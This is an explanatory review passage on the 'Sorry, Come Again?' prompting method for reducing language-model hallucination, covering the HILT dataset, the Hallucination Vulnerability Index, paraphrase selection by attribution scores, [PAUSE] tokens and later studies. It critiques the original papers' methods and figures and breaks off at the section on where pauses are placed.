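# "Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting: Amit Sheth and Coauthors on Reducing Hallucination with Paraphrased Prompts and [PAUSE] Tokens

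## Earlier work: measuring hallucination and linking it to prompt wording

"Sorry, Come Again?" prompting (SCA) is a method for reducing the number of false statements a language model produces by changing its prompt. Seven researchers proposed it in March 2024 in *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (Rawte, Priya et al., 2024). The method rewrites a request into the paraphrase that a given model appears to process best, then inserts [PAUSE] tokens, which have no meaning of their own but give the model extra steps of computation. Vipula Rawte, the first author, worked at the AI Institute of the University of South Carolina, as did Amit Sheth, the sixth author and Rawte's doctoral adviser, and Amitava Das, the last author. The other four came from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, the Islamic University of Technology in Bangladesh, and Stanford and Amazon.

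A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting from the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior in a chosen way. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true, and models sometimes produce text that reads well but is wrong or invented, which researchers call hallucination.

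"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, applies the term to text that is false, unfaithful to the input, or logically inconsistent. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations and found that definitions and practices varied substantially. The South Carolina group uses the term to mean departures from fact. Its three members, Rawte, Sheth and Das, reviewed the field in September 2023 in *A Survey of Hallucination in Large Foundation Models*. That same year, they and their coauthors released the two studies on which SCA is based.

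### Sorting and labelling hallucinations

In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the larger of these studies, Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) introduce a vocabulary for hallucination, a dataset and a score. They call a false response to a true prompt a factual mirage, and an elaboration on a false prompt a silver lining. In one factual mirage, a model asked about the engineering of the Eiffel Tower wrote that the tower opened in 1889 for the centenary of the "European Civil War", when it was the centenary of the French Revolution. In one silver lining, a model given the false news that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married invented a California ceremony with fifty guests and an ex-husband playing the saxophone. SCA covers only factual mirages.

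The authors then split each kind into intrinsic and extrinsic cases, though their definitions are loose. An intrinsic factual mirage is a correct answer with extra material. In their example, a model answers a prompt about the capital of France and adds that Paris is "also the world fashion capital", which many readers would not call false. An extrinsic factual mirage is factually wrong. When the prompt is false, an unconvincing story instead counts as intrinsic and a detailed, persuasive one as extrinsic. The authors regard extrinsic cases as riskier because a reader cannot check them against the prompt.

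A separate label records what sort of thing the model got wrong. Each count below is the sum of the dataset's published figures for true and false prompts.

| Category | What the model produces | Example | Labelled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual voice | A quotation nobody said | Pfizer's chief executive on "a giant leap for humanity" | 42,544 |
| Generated golem | A person who does not exist | Hasan Cetin, a rescuer after the earthquake in Turkey | 18,971 |
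| Geographic erratum | A wrong place | A British prime minister visits the Pentagon while in India | 18,812 |
| Numeric nuisance | A wrong date, age or amount | Twitter cuts 600 staff (it was 200) | 16,245 |
| Time wrap | Events from different periods run together | Barack Obama as president during the war in Ukraine | 12,170 |
| Acronym ambiguity | A wrong expansion of an acronym | RLHF as "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback" | 4,310 |

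The dataset is HILT, short for HallucInation eLiciTation. Rawte and colleagues used tweets from the New York Times as true prompts and headlines from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as false ones. They collected 75,000 passages, 5,000 from each of 15 models, half in response to true prompts and half to false ones. The models range from XLNet, with 340 million parameters, to GPT-4. All are now old, and hallucinations have since become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The hallucination rates therefore matter less today than how the group measured them.

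Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the passages sentence by sentence. The authors admitted only workers who scored above 90% on a sample the authors had labelled themselves. They gathered four labels per sentence and combined them with MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each worker is. This was careful by the standards of crowd labelling. Published agreement on the Times passages was also good, with a Fleiss's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.79 for the intrinsic–extrinsic label and 0.78 for the category. But those figures come from three graduate students who labelled a tenth of the data, so they don't measure agreement among the crowd workers. The written guidelines also go from splitting up the passage to choosing labels with no step for looking anything up, which is a problem when a label depends on a fact such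 as whether a rescuer named Hasan Cetin exists.

The authors also make an arithmetic error in reporting 129,000 hallucinated sentences. One of the four column totals they add up, for intrinsic silver linings, is exactly twice the sum of its entries. Correcting it lowers the overall total to about 113,000.

### The Hallucination Vulnerability Index

To rank the models, the authors define a Hallucination Vulnerability Index, or HVI, which runs from 0 to 100:

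HVI = 100 / (2U) × Σ [ (N − N(EFM)) × (1 − P(EFM) + δ₁) + (N − N(ESL)) × (1 − P(ESL) + δ₂) ]

Here U is the number of sentences a model has produced, and N is the number that contain a hallucination. N(EFM) and N(ESL) are the numbers of extrinsic factual mirages and extrinsic silver linings. The two δ terms are correction factors that equal zero on a first pass. The authors do not define P, which could be the share of extrinsic cases among all sentences or among the hallucinated ones. The sum sign is presumably a mistake because nothing inside it changes from one sentence to the next, so the calculation below omits it.

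Suppose a model produces 100 sentences, of which 40 contain hallucinations, all intrinsic. The extrinsic counts and the P terms are zero. The bracket is 40 + 40 = 80, so the score is 100/200 × 80 = 40. That looks sensible, since 40% of the sentences are hallucinated.

Now suppose the same 40 consist of 20 extrinsic factual mirages and 20 extrinsic silver linings. Each half of the bracket becomes (40 − 20) × (1 − P). The score is 16 if P is the share among all sentences (0.2) and 10 if P is the share among hallucinated sentences (0.5). By the authors' own standards this model is worse than the other, yet its score is less than half as high. They say they disregarded variations among intrinsic cases because these are "relatively minor". But subtracting an extrinsic count from N removes serious cases and keeps the minor ones.

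A second pass takes the mean and standard deviation of the 15 first scores, derives the δ terms from each model's rank, and rescales the results. Since the ranks come from the first pass, it is hard to see how this would undo the reversal. The authors' code may well compute something else, but the index as published cannot support a ranking of models. Some of the conclusions drawn from it are also doubtful for other reasons. The authors report that invented quotations increase significantly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but their table of scores by category lists 8 for GPT-3.5 and 0 for GPT-4. They also report that models without reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgments of a model's answers) tend to hallucinate more, but say they have not evaluated this extensively.

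### Two repairs made after the text exists

Rawte and colleagues then propose two ways of repairing text a model has already written. One replaces the words that are hardest to predict, which is usually measured by entropy. If the candidates for a position have probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one candidate is certain and large when many are about equally likely. Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so they run the finished text through a small open model to find its high-entropy words. They mask those words, treating adjacent ones as a single unit, and have another model fill the gaps. They tried 16 pairings of a model that finds the words with one that replaces them on text from GPT-3, and the best pairing lowered hallucination by 10.66, presumably percentage points.

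The worked examples show where such a gain might come from. A passage in which President Obama declines to send troops to Ukraine becomes one in which "the country would not deploy troops to unknown". A passage on oil rigs now contains the phrase "a total of number wells". The replacements remove the false claims along with most of the information. This is roughly what the authors intend, since they recommend less concrete words wherever a model is uncertain. The size of the gain is also in doubt. In the table of scores by category, GPT-3's scores are identical before and after word replacement in all six categories, for both true and false prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 10.66.

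The group used the other repair, a fact check by web search, for longer. It relies on textual entailment, which means deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. A program sends the prompt to Google's search service, retrieves the top 20 documents and keeps the 20 sentences most similar to the prompt. RoBERTa Large, a language model trained on labelled sentence pairs, then compares every sentence of the generated text with those 20. Each generated sentence gets a score for support, for refutation and for "not enough information". A person reviews the sentences that score higher on refutation or missing information. The SCA paper later reports its gains in the support score.

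The check flagged 26% of sentences, which Rawte and colleagues read as the share of the text that needed rewriting. But a flag doesn't establish that a sentence is wrong. The program selects evidence for its closeness to the prompt, and such evidence often doesn't mention a detail that the model added, whether right or wrong. Six annotators judged a sample of 2,000 items after word replacement, but for the web check Rawte and colleagues assumed, without testing the result, that a sentence rewritten by a human contains no hallucination. The fall in GPT-3's score for muddled timelines on true prompts, from 92 to 38, therefore reflects how much the check flagged and the assumption that people would fix all of it.

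The group later found a further weakness in entailment models. Its 2023 paper lists Barack Obama and Joe Biden as a pair of names that the check can tell apart, but in *FACtual enTailment fOr hallucInation Detection*, Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2024) used the same two presidents to illustrate what standard entailment models miss. They built a dataset, FACTOID, to train a detector that also marks the wrong words.

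### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

Repairs of this sort do not change the prompt. Part of the group studied the prompt itself in a preliminary study from September 2023, *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2023). They gave 2,500 New York Times tweets to 15 models and had crowd workers label the responses. They then compared hallucination across prompts that scored low, medium or high on three measures of wording.

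The wording study appears to be a new analysis of HILT's labels rather than independent evidence. It uses HILT's 15 models, and its counts of hallucinated sentences (14,850 with invented persons, 13,050 with wrong locations, 7,275 with wrong numbers, 1,225 with wrong acronyms) exactly match HILT's factual-mirage counts for the same categories. Any errors in HILT's labels would therefore carry over to the wording study.

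Readability comes from a formula that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

Readability = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The study's example of an easy sentence, "The sun rises in the east every morning," has eight words. If "every" has two syllables, as most people say it, the sentence has 11, and the score is 206.835 − 8.12 − 116.325, or about 82. If "every" has three, the score is about 72. The SCA paper gives 75.5, which matches neither. The discrepancy is small, but it points to a limitation of the score for short texts. One syllable can move the score of a tweet-length text by several points, and here it moves it by more than ten.

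Formality comes from Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele, who in 1999 proposed counting parts of speech, each as a percentage of all words:

Formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

The sunrise sentence has three nouns (37.5%), one preposition (12.5%), two articles (25%) and one verb (12.5%). With "every" left out as a determiner, the score is (37.5 + 12.5 + 25 − 12.5 + 100) ÷ 2, or about 81. That puts a simple sentence in the study's highest band for formality. In the SCA paper, Rawte and colleagues give only 62 to their own example of formal prose, a description of a wooden cupboard with gold inlays. The formula measures something closer to the density of nouns than to decorum and politeness, which is how the wording study introduces formality. Readers should therefore take "more formal prompts" in the findings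 to mean something closer to prompts dense in nouns.

Concreteness is the average of ratings that people have given to individual words, from 1 for abstract to 5 for something one can see or touch:

Concreteness = (rating of word 1 + … + rating of word n) ÷ n

The ratings cover 37,058 English words and 2,896 two-word expressions. In the SCA paper's examples, "apple" is rated 5, "dog" 4 and "justice" 1, so the three would average 3.3. This average ignores how the words fit together, so a prompt full of concrete nouns can still be an unclear request.

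Rawte and colleagues found that more formal prompts were associated with less hallucination, mainly of people and locations. More concrete prompts were also associated with less hallucination, mainly of numbers and acronyms. Both patterns were clearer in GPT-4 and Meta's OPT than in weaker systems. Prompts that were easier to read tended to produce fewer hallucinations, but so did some that were formal and hard to read, and the authors call the readability result somewhat inconclusive.

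The study presents these results in three charts and a few bullet points, with no significance tests. A larger problem is that the prompts differ in much more than wording. A tweet dense with names and places is probably about a different kind of event from one written in loose, abstract language, and the models' training data may have included more about the former. Separating the effect of wording from that of subject would require rewording the same tweet and comparing the answers. The measures also overlap, as the group later acknowledged, since a sentence with many long nouns will tend to score high on formality and low on readability. The findings are reasonable grounds for an experiment on rewording. SCA runs a wider analysis of the same kind, on 21 models, and then in effect tries to turn the findings into a technique.

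These findings are compatible with the advice to make uncertain passages in a model's output less concrete, which leaves fewer details that could be wrong. A specific question helps in a different way, by reducing how much the model has to guess.

### From repair to avoidance

If wording does affect hallucination, one can intervene before the model writes anything. Rawte's 2025 dissertation, which Sheth supervised, calls this avoidance and places SCA under that heading. It places HILT under characterization, HVI under quantification, the entailment detector under detection, and a later method that draws on retrieved documents under mitigation. *Hallucination in Large Foundation Models* (Rawte, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial offered in May 2026 at the LREC conference on language resources, still included the older terms "factual mirage" and "silver lining".

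In the SCA paper, Rawte and colleagues use comprehension to explain why prompt wording should matter for avoiding hallucination. They suggest that a prompt that is hard to understand leaves gaps, which the model fills with guesses that are sometimes true. Better comprehension should then reduce hallucination. The 2023 studies measured properties of prompts and errors in answers, but not comprehension. Rawte and colleagues therefore had to provide a measure of comprehension specific to each model, because they hold that a phrasing that suits one model may not suit another.

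## How the method chooses a paraphrase for a given model

Before turning to comprehension, Rawte and colleagues repeated their wording study on more models. They gave 2,500 New York Times tweets to each of 21 models and collected 52,500 passages. They kept fourteen models from the 2023 study, dropped GPT-3, and added seven others, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. Crowd workers labelled the passages much as they had for HILT. The dataset, SCA-90K, contains 89,610 hallucinated sentences: 36,105 with events at the wrong time, 32,190 with wrong locations, 11,745 with wrong numbers and 9,570 with invented persons.

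These four counts are exact multiples of 435 (83, 74, 27 and 22 times). Independent tallies would almost never share so large a factor. The pattern would arise if the group had found 206 hallucinated sentences in a sample and multiplied each count by 435, but the paper mentions no scaling. If so, the analysis rests on far fewer labels than the name SCA-90K suggests.

As they did in 2023, Sheth and coauthors compared hallucination across low, middle and high bands of each wording measure. They report that concreteness scores from 2.2 to 3.3 work best and that models do not process prompts above 3.3 well. Yet in the same list of findings, they advise raising a prompt's concreteness to prevent hallucinated persons and locations.

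Both statements can hold only for prompts that start with a low score, and few prompts have much room to rise. The middle band runs from 3.03 to 3.47, one standard deviation (0.22) either side of 3.25, so an average prompt is already just under the 3.3 ceiling. In a ten-word prompt, replacing one word rated 2 with one rated 5 adds 0.3, enough to put an average prompt over the ceiling. In 2023 the low band ended at 2.5, so a prompt scoring 2.9 was in the middle band then but is in the low band now. The benefits also changed, from numbers and acronyms in the first study to persons and locations in the second.

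Sheth and his coauthors use two measurements to choose a paraphrase from a set of machine-written candidates. The procedure doesn't use concreteness, readability or formality, even though they name concreteness as the property to act on.

### Writing the candidates

GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) writes up to five paraphrases of each prompt. The researchers preferred it to two smaller models, Pegasus and T5, based on coverage, correctness and diversity. Coverage reflects how many paraphrases differ from the original by more than two word edits, though the paper gives no unit for the score. Correctness is the share of paraphrases that an entailment model classifies as following from the original. Diversity is the inverse of BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share.

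| Paraphrasing model | Diversity | Correctness (%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 7.72 | 88.16 | 35.51 |
| Pegasus | 3.76 | 94.38 | 32.46 |
| T5 | 3.17 | 83.84 | 30.26 |

GPT-3 wins on variety, not on accuracy. Almost 12% of its paraphrases failed the entailment check, about twice the rate for Pegasus.

The figures also come from a different task. An identical table appears in *FACTIFY-5WQA* (Rani, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2023), a fact-checking paper by several of the same researchers, including Sheth and Das. *FACTIFY-5WQA* paraphrased factual claims, not prompts. The difference matters for correctness because an entailment check compares statements, and many prompts are questions, which are neither true nor false. The SCA paper's appendix still uses the word "claims", and it lists a different model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, as the best.

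### Scoring the words

The method next estimates how much each word influences the model. Its main tool is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A language model turns every word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Integrated gradients start from a blank input, such as all zeros, move toward the real input in small steps, and add up the gradients along the way:

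IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the blank one, F is the model's output and α is the share of the path covered so far. A word's attribution score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. The scores of all the words add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the blank one. For example, if F multiplies two inputs, 0.5 and 0.8, the output rises from 0 to 0.4 along the path, and each input gets a score of 0.2.

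A straight path works poorly for language because a point halfway between "Boston" and a blank corresponds to no word. Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) notes that moving all the words at once can also create sentences with no clear meaning, so its variant moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. Sanyal and Ren's *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with points that lie close to real words. Rawte and colleagues did not know which of the three methods would suit hallucination best, so they averaged the scores from all three. This is a cautious choice, but it assumes that the scores are on comparable scales.

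Sheth and his coauthors do not specify what F is. Sanyal and Ren define it for a text classifier, which gives one number per label. A model writing an answer produces a new set of probabilities for every token, so one could measure a word's influence on the first token, on the whole answer or on something else, and the results would differ.

Calling the outcome "comprehension" is a bigger inference, because a high score means only that a word changed the output, for better or worse. If "Tea" pushes a model toward a false answer about British tea companies, "Tea" still scores high. Sheth and his coauthors call their reading a working hypothesis and accept that it needs scrutiny. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that integrated gradients and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model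 will behave. They note that once the goal is clear, running the model many times can work better. For SCA, that would mean giving the model all six versions of a question and checking the answers, which the web-based fact check from Sheth's group could do.

Computing gradients also requires access to a model's internal weights. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, two of the 21 models, and "Sorry, Come Again?" does not explain how paraphrases were scored for them. Gradients from an open model could be used instead, but that would undercut the premise that each model has its own best phrasing.

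### From word scores to a comprehension score

Rawte and colleagues describe comprehension as two conditions: every word in the prompt should score above a threshold, and the model should read all the topic words well. The procedure they publish as Algorithm 1 contains no threshold. Together with a worked example in the appendix, it amounts to this:

1. List every word that occurs in the original prompt or in any paraphrase.
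2. For each version, record the averaged attribution score of every word on the list, entering 0 for words that the version lacks.
3. Average these records across all the versions.
4. Measure how close each version's record is to that average.
5. Compute a second similarity that gives weight to the prompt's topics.
6. Take the equal-weight average of the two similarities, called the comprehension score, and choose the version with the highest.

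Step 4 uses cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers A and B, this is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

where A · B multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no nonzero entries in common. The paper calls it a distance, although larger values mean that two versions are closer.

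Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so doubling the influence of every word in a version would not change its similarity to a given average. A version whose words all fall below the threshold can therefore score higher than one whose words all pass. The procedure favors versions that are typical of the set, but nothing in the definition of comprehension explains why a model should understand those versions best.

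Step 5 uses latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard form of topic modelling, so that the choice of paraphrase takes account of the prompt's subject. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words with probabilities, and it infers both from which words tend to occur together. Here the documents are the original prompt and its five paraphrases, from which the program extracts three topics of five words each. Researchers normally use LDA on large collections, and six sentences that repeat most of each other's words provide little evidence of which words tend to occur together.

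The two accounts of this step also differ. Algorithm 1 compares each paraphrase's topics with those of the original prompt, while the worked example compares every version with the average. Algorithm 1 scores only the paraphrases, even though "Sorry, Come Again?" stresses that the original prompt may be the best one.

### The Boston Tea Party example

The worked example starts from the question "Which individuals possessed the ships that were associated with the Boston Tea Party?" The winning paraphrase changes only the opening, to "Who were the owners of the ships". Rawte and colleagues do not say which model the scores belong to. They mark two paraphrases as correct, presumably because the model answered them correctly.

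| Version | Readability | Formality | Concreteness | Comprehension score | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.46 | 51.5 | 3.27 | 0.643 | No |
| First paraphrase | 58.41 | 53.5 | 2.97 | 0.756 | Yes |
| Fourth paraphrase | 53.65 | 54.0 | 3.51 | Not given | Yes |
| Fifth paraphrase | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.354 | No |

The wording measures fit the group's findings poorly. The original prompt has no mark even though its concreteness is within the recommended range, and the fourth paraphrase has a mark even though its concreteness is outside that range. The winning paraphrase differs most from the original in readability, which the group considers the weakest of the three signals.

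In the printed calculation, each version's topic similarity equals its plain similarity to four decimal places, so averaging the two changes nothing. (For the fifth paraphrase both are 0.3654, so the printed average of 0.354 is an error.) Other figures look like placeholders, so the example illustrates the steps but doesn't document a real run. The word "Which" scores 0.19, 0.22 and 0.01 under the three attribution methods, which average 0.14, but the example gives 0.01. The probabilities of three words in a single topic add up to 1.11, although the total for all the words in a topic can't exceed 1.

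Following Algorithm 1 exactly could reverse the outcome. If the program also scored the original prompt, the original would have a topic similarity of 1 with itself and score (0.6435 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.82. The first paraphrase would need a topic similarity of about 0.89 to beat that.

Shared vocabulary alone can produce the same order as in the paper. If every word scores 1 in the versions that contain it and 0 in the others, no language model is involved, yet the first paraphrase still ranks highest, with a similarity of 0.92, followed by the original at 0.87 and the fifth paraphrase at 0.86. This one example doesn't rule out that attribution sometimes affects the choice, but it means that a plausible winner is not evidence of a model's comprehension.

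The candidate paraphrases vary in quality. The third begins "The Boston Tea Party had a group named after them", a claim that the original doesn't make, and the fourth is ungrammatical. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a paraphrasing system that separately checks similarity of meaning, realism and adherence to the rewriting instruction. They found that these controlled paraphrases revealed model weaknesses that did not appear with unconstrained ones.

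An earlier version of the example is further from a paraphrase. In the 2023 wording study, Rawte and colleagues first asked "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?", and the model answered that the ships were British-owned. They then asked "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?", and the model named Francis Rotch. The second question gives the owner's nationality and trade, names the ship, and asks about one ship instead of three. Someone who could write it would already know that the first answer was wrong. The 2024 version is a fairer illustration because it adds no facts.

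### What later studies found about rewriting

Later work gives qualified support to the idea that wording affects accuracy. In *The Illusionist's Prompt*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded test questions to lower their readability, formality or concreteness. GPT-4o's factual accuracy fell in all three cases, most of all for concreteness. This is closer to an experiment than the group's comparison of different tweets, because the reworded questions kept their subject. But the accuracy figures are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests a small sample. The average formality score also barely changed in the formality test, so something else probably caused the drop in accuracy there. The results also leave open whether better wording helps with an ordinary question.

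*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, casts doubt on the SCA paper's claim that models struggle with the same prompts as people do. Watson, Cho and colleagues had a model tag 369,837 questions for features that confuse human readers, then generated six paraphrases of each question and counted how many led GPT-4o to hallucinate. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of a riskier rating, and those with complex clauses had 1.8 times the odds. Rare words, which trouble human readers, raised the odds by only 10%, and naming people or places made no measurable difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that vague requests are a bigger problem than hard or abstract vocabulary.

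Much of the same team, at JPMorgan, also tested whether a program can learn which rewrite to use. The program in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025) takes 17 yes-or-no features of a question as input and picks one of five rewrites: paraphrase it, simplify it, resolve vague references, expand it with detail or define its terms. GPT-4o answers the rewritten question, an automatic metric scores the answer against a reference, and the program uses the score to adjust its later choices. This requires known answers for training but no access to the model's weights. The team found that applying some of the rewrites to every question did worse than leaving the questions alone, and that no single rewrite suited all questions.

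In the latest version of the study, *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), mean accuracy over 16 test settings was 0.681 with no rewriting, 0.682 when the program always paraphrased, 0.619 when it always expanded and 0.766 with the best learner. Always paraphrasing made almost no difference, so the improvement depends on how well the learner chooses.

The size of the learner's gain is harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original form and incorrectly in one to three of five rewordings. With the original benchmark wording, rewriting rarely helped. A learner without the 17 features still reached 0.756, seven points above the best single rewrite. It could only choose among the five rewrites without regard to the question, which should not beat the best one by that much. Some of the gain probably comes from another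 difference between the fixed and adaptive runs rather than from matching rewrites to questions.

That study used a single answering model, so it cannot test SCA's central claim that different models need different phrasings. Han, Seo and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing it in *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*. They defined twelve ways of rewording a mathematics problem, such as shortening the text, renaming variables or breaking the problem into steps. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and five models attempted 500 problems from a standard benchmark, with three runs each.

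| Model | Original only (%) | One paraphrase only (%) | Original plus five paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.1 | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.3 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.2 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.4 |

Replacing the prompt with a single paraphrase, as SCA does, raised the weakest model's score a great deal and lowered the strongest one's by four points. Much of this difference may come from how much help each model needs. The gain for the small Llama model is probably overstated, because Han and colleagues picked the most effective types of paraphrase by testing that model on the same 500 problems. They also trained a selector to predict which types would help with a given problem. It brought GPT-4o to 68.7%, slightly above its score with the original wording, but left the small Llama model at 43.1%,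 no better than the fixed set of five. The models in the study are now well behind the leading ones, which may have still less to gain.

Other researchers have moved away from choosing among finished paraphrases. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* presents HalluciBot, a model that estimates how likely a question is to cause a hallucination before any language model answers it. *RoParQ* (2025) collects questions that models answer correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, and trains models to answer more consistently instead of changing the prompt.

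## How [PAUSE] tokens are placed and how a model is trained to use them

The other half of SCA keeps the chosen wording and gives the model more computation to process it. Rawte and colleagues insert [PAUSE] tokens into the prompt and train the model to use them. They compare this to people pausing in a long sentence to take in what they have read. The comparison is loose because waiting doesn't help a language model, although extra tokens can, even meaningless ones.

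### What a meaningless token can do

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Most models compute each vector only from those at the same and earlier positions in the layer below. The top layer's vector at the last position determines the next token. A 20-token prompt therefore gives the model 20 vectors per layer, and adding ten [PAUSE] tokens raises that to 30.

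A [PAUSE] token adds no information of its own, but the model can use its vectors to combine information from all the preceding text in ways the other positions lacked the capacity for. Every later position can then use the result. Because a pause can draw only on the words before it, it has access to the whole question only when it comes at the end.

[PAUSE] tokens give a transformer more computation without adding sequential steps. It processes the pauses in parallel, so a result from the top layer at one pause can't feed into the bottom layer at the next. When a model writes out its reasoning, each written token is fed back into the bottom layer, which allows a much longer chain of steps.

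Even so, London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that pauses can let a transformer compute more functions. They compared transformers with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where both have a fixed number of layers and the transformers have fixed numerical precision. In the proof, each pause stands for a gate or a wire. One transformer layer copies the inputs to the wires, and the next combines them at the gates. Without pauses, the length of the prompt limits the size of the circuit the transformer can imitate, and some functions need a larger circuit.

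The proof gives SCA limited support because the number of pauses it uses can exceed the length of the prompt by orders of magnitude, whereas SCA adds two to ten at a time. The proof also doesn't establish whether a model would learn such a computation through training. London and Kanade trained small transformers to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without pauses, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, and adding one pause per bit improved it greatly. But the transformers learned the task only when they were also trained on what to compute at intermediate positions.

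### The first experiments, and whether fine-tuning is enough

SCA takes its pauses from *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on web text, inserting pauses at random places. The number of pauses was 10% of the sequence length. The models didn't have to predict the pauses, since the aim was to delay the next real word. In fine-tuning, the researchers appended 10 or 50 pauses to each prompt and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

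They also tried adding pauses only during fine-tuning, to a model pretrained without them. The table gives percentages of correct answers for the larger model, averaged over five runs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for 10 pauses and the second for 50.

| Test | Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a passage | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
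| CommonsenseQA | Use everyday knowledge | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| Natural Questions | Recall a fact | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| Web Questions | Recall a fact | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 13.8 / 16.0 |

SCA adds pauses to existing models, so the relevant column is the one for fine-tuning only, where the gains are small. The two fact-recall tests are the closest match to the false statements SCA tries to reduce. Fine-tuning with pauses made almost no difference on one and lowered the score on the other, although the Web Questions results varied a lot between runs. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to compute its answer quickly, and that fine-tuning does not easily change this.

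Later work shows that this obstacle can sometimes be overcome. In *Catch Your Breath* (2025), Galashov, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma3-4B with three pauses after every token. Its score rose from 47.6% to 53.2% on GSM8K and from 49.2% to 52.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The team attributes the difference from the 2023 result partly to the regular placement of the pauses and partly to changes in how the model represents their positions. The added pauses make the text four times as long. SCA uses far fewer pauses, so it is closer to the setting in which fine-tuning alone did little.

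### "Lost in the middle"

Rawte and colleagues put pauses inside the prompt, not just at its end, because of a finding in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20% when the passage was elsewhere, and in the worst case it fell below the 56.1% the model achieved with no passages.

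Rawte and colleagues take this to mean that models neglect the words in the middle of a longer prompt. But Liu and colleagues used passages of up to 100 tokens, so a prompt with 20 of them could be about 2,000 tokens long. The Boston Tea Party question in the SCA paper has 13 words, and the prompts in its dataset are tweets. So a model that misses one of 20 passages may still have no trouble with the middle of a sentence.

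*Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (Begin, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites SCA as a precedent and tests pauses on inputs long enough for the problem to arise. The team hid a fact in texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, put a pause after every paragraph, and scored how well a model retrieved the fact. After fine-tuning with pauses, the average score rose by 10.61% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 3.57% for one with 8 billion. Pauses without fine-tuning changed the averages by less than 2% in either direction.

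The larger gain comes mostly from one text length. At 32,000 tokens, the smaller model improved by 68%, but its original score was unusually low, lower than at 64,000 tokens. Excluding that length, its average gain is about 2.5%, and at 128,000 tokens its score fell 11%. The results for shorter texts are more relevant to SCA. Up to 8,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model had a perfect score with or without pause-tuning, and the smaller model's score changed by less than 2%. Pauses may help with long documents, but these results give little reason to expect them to help with a one-sentence question.

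### Where the pauses go

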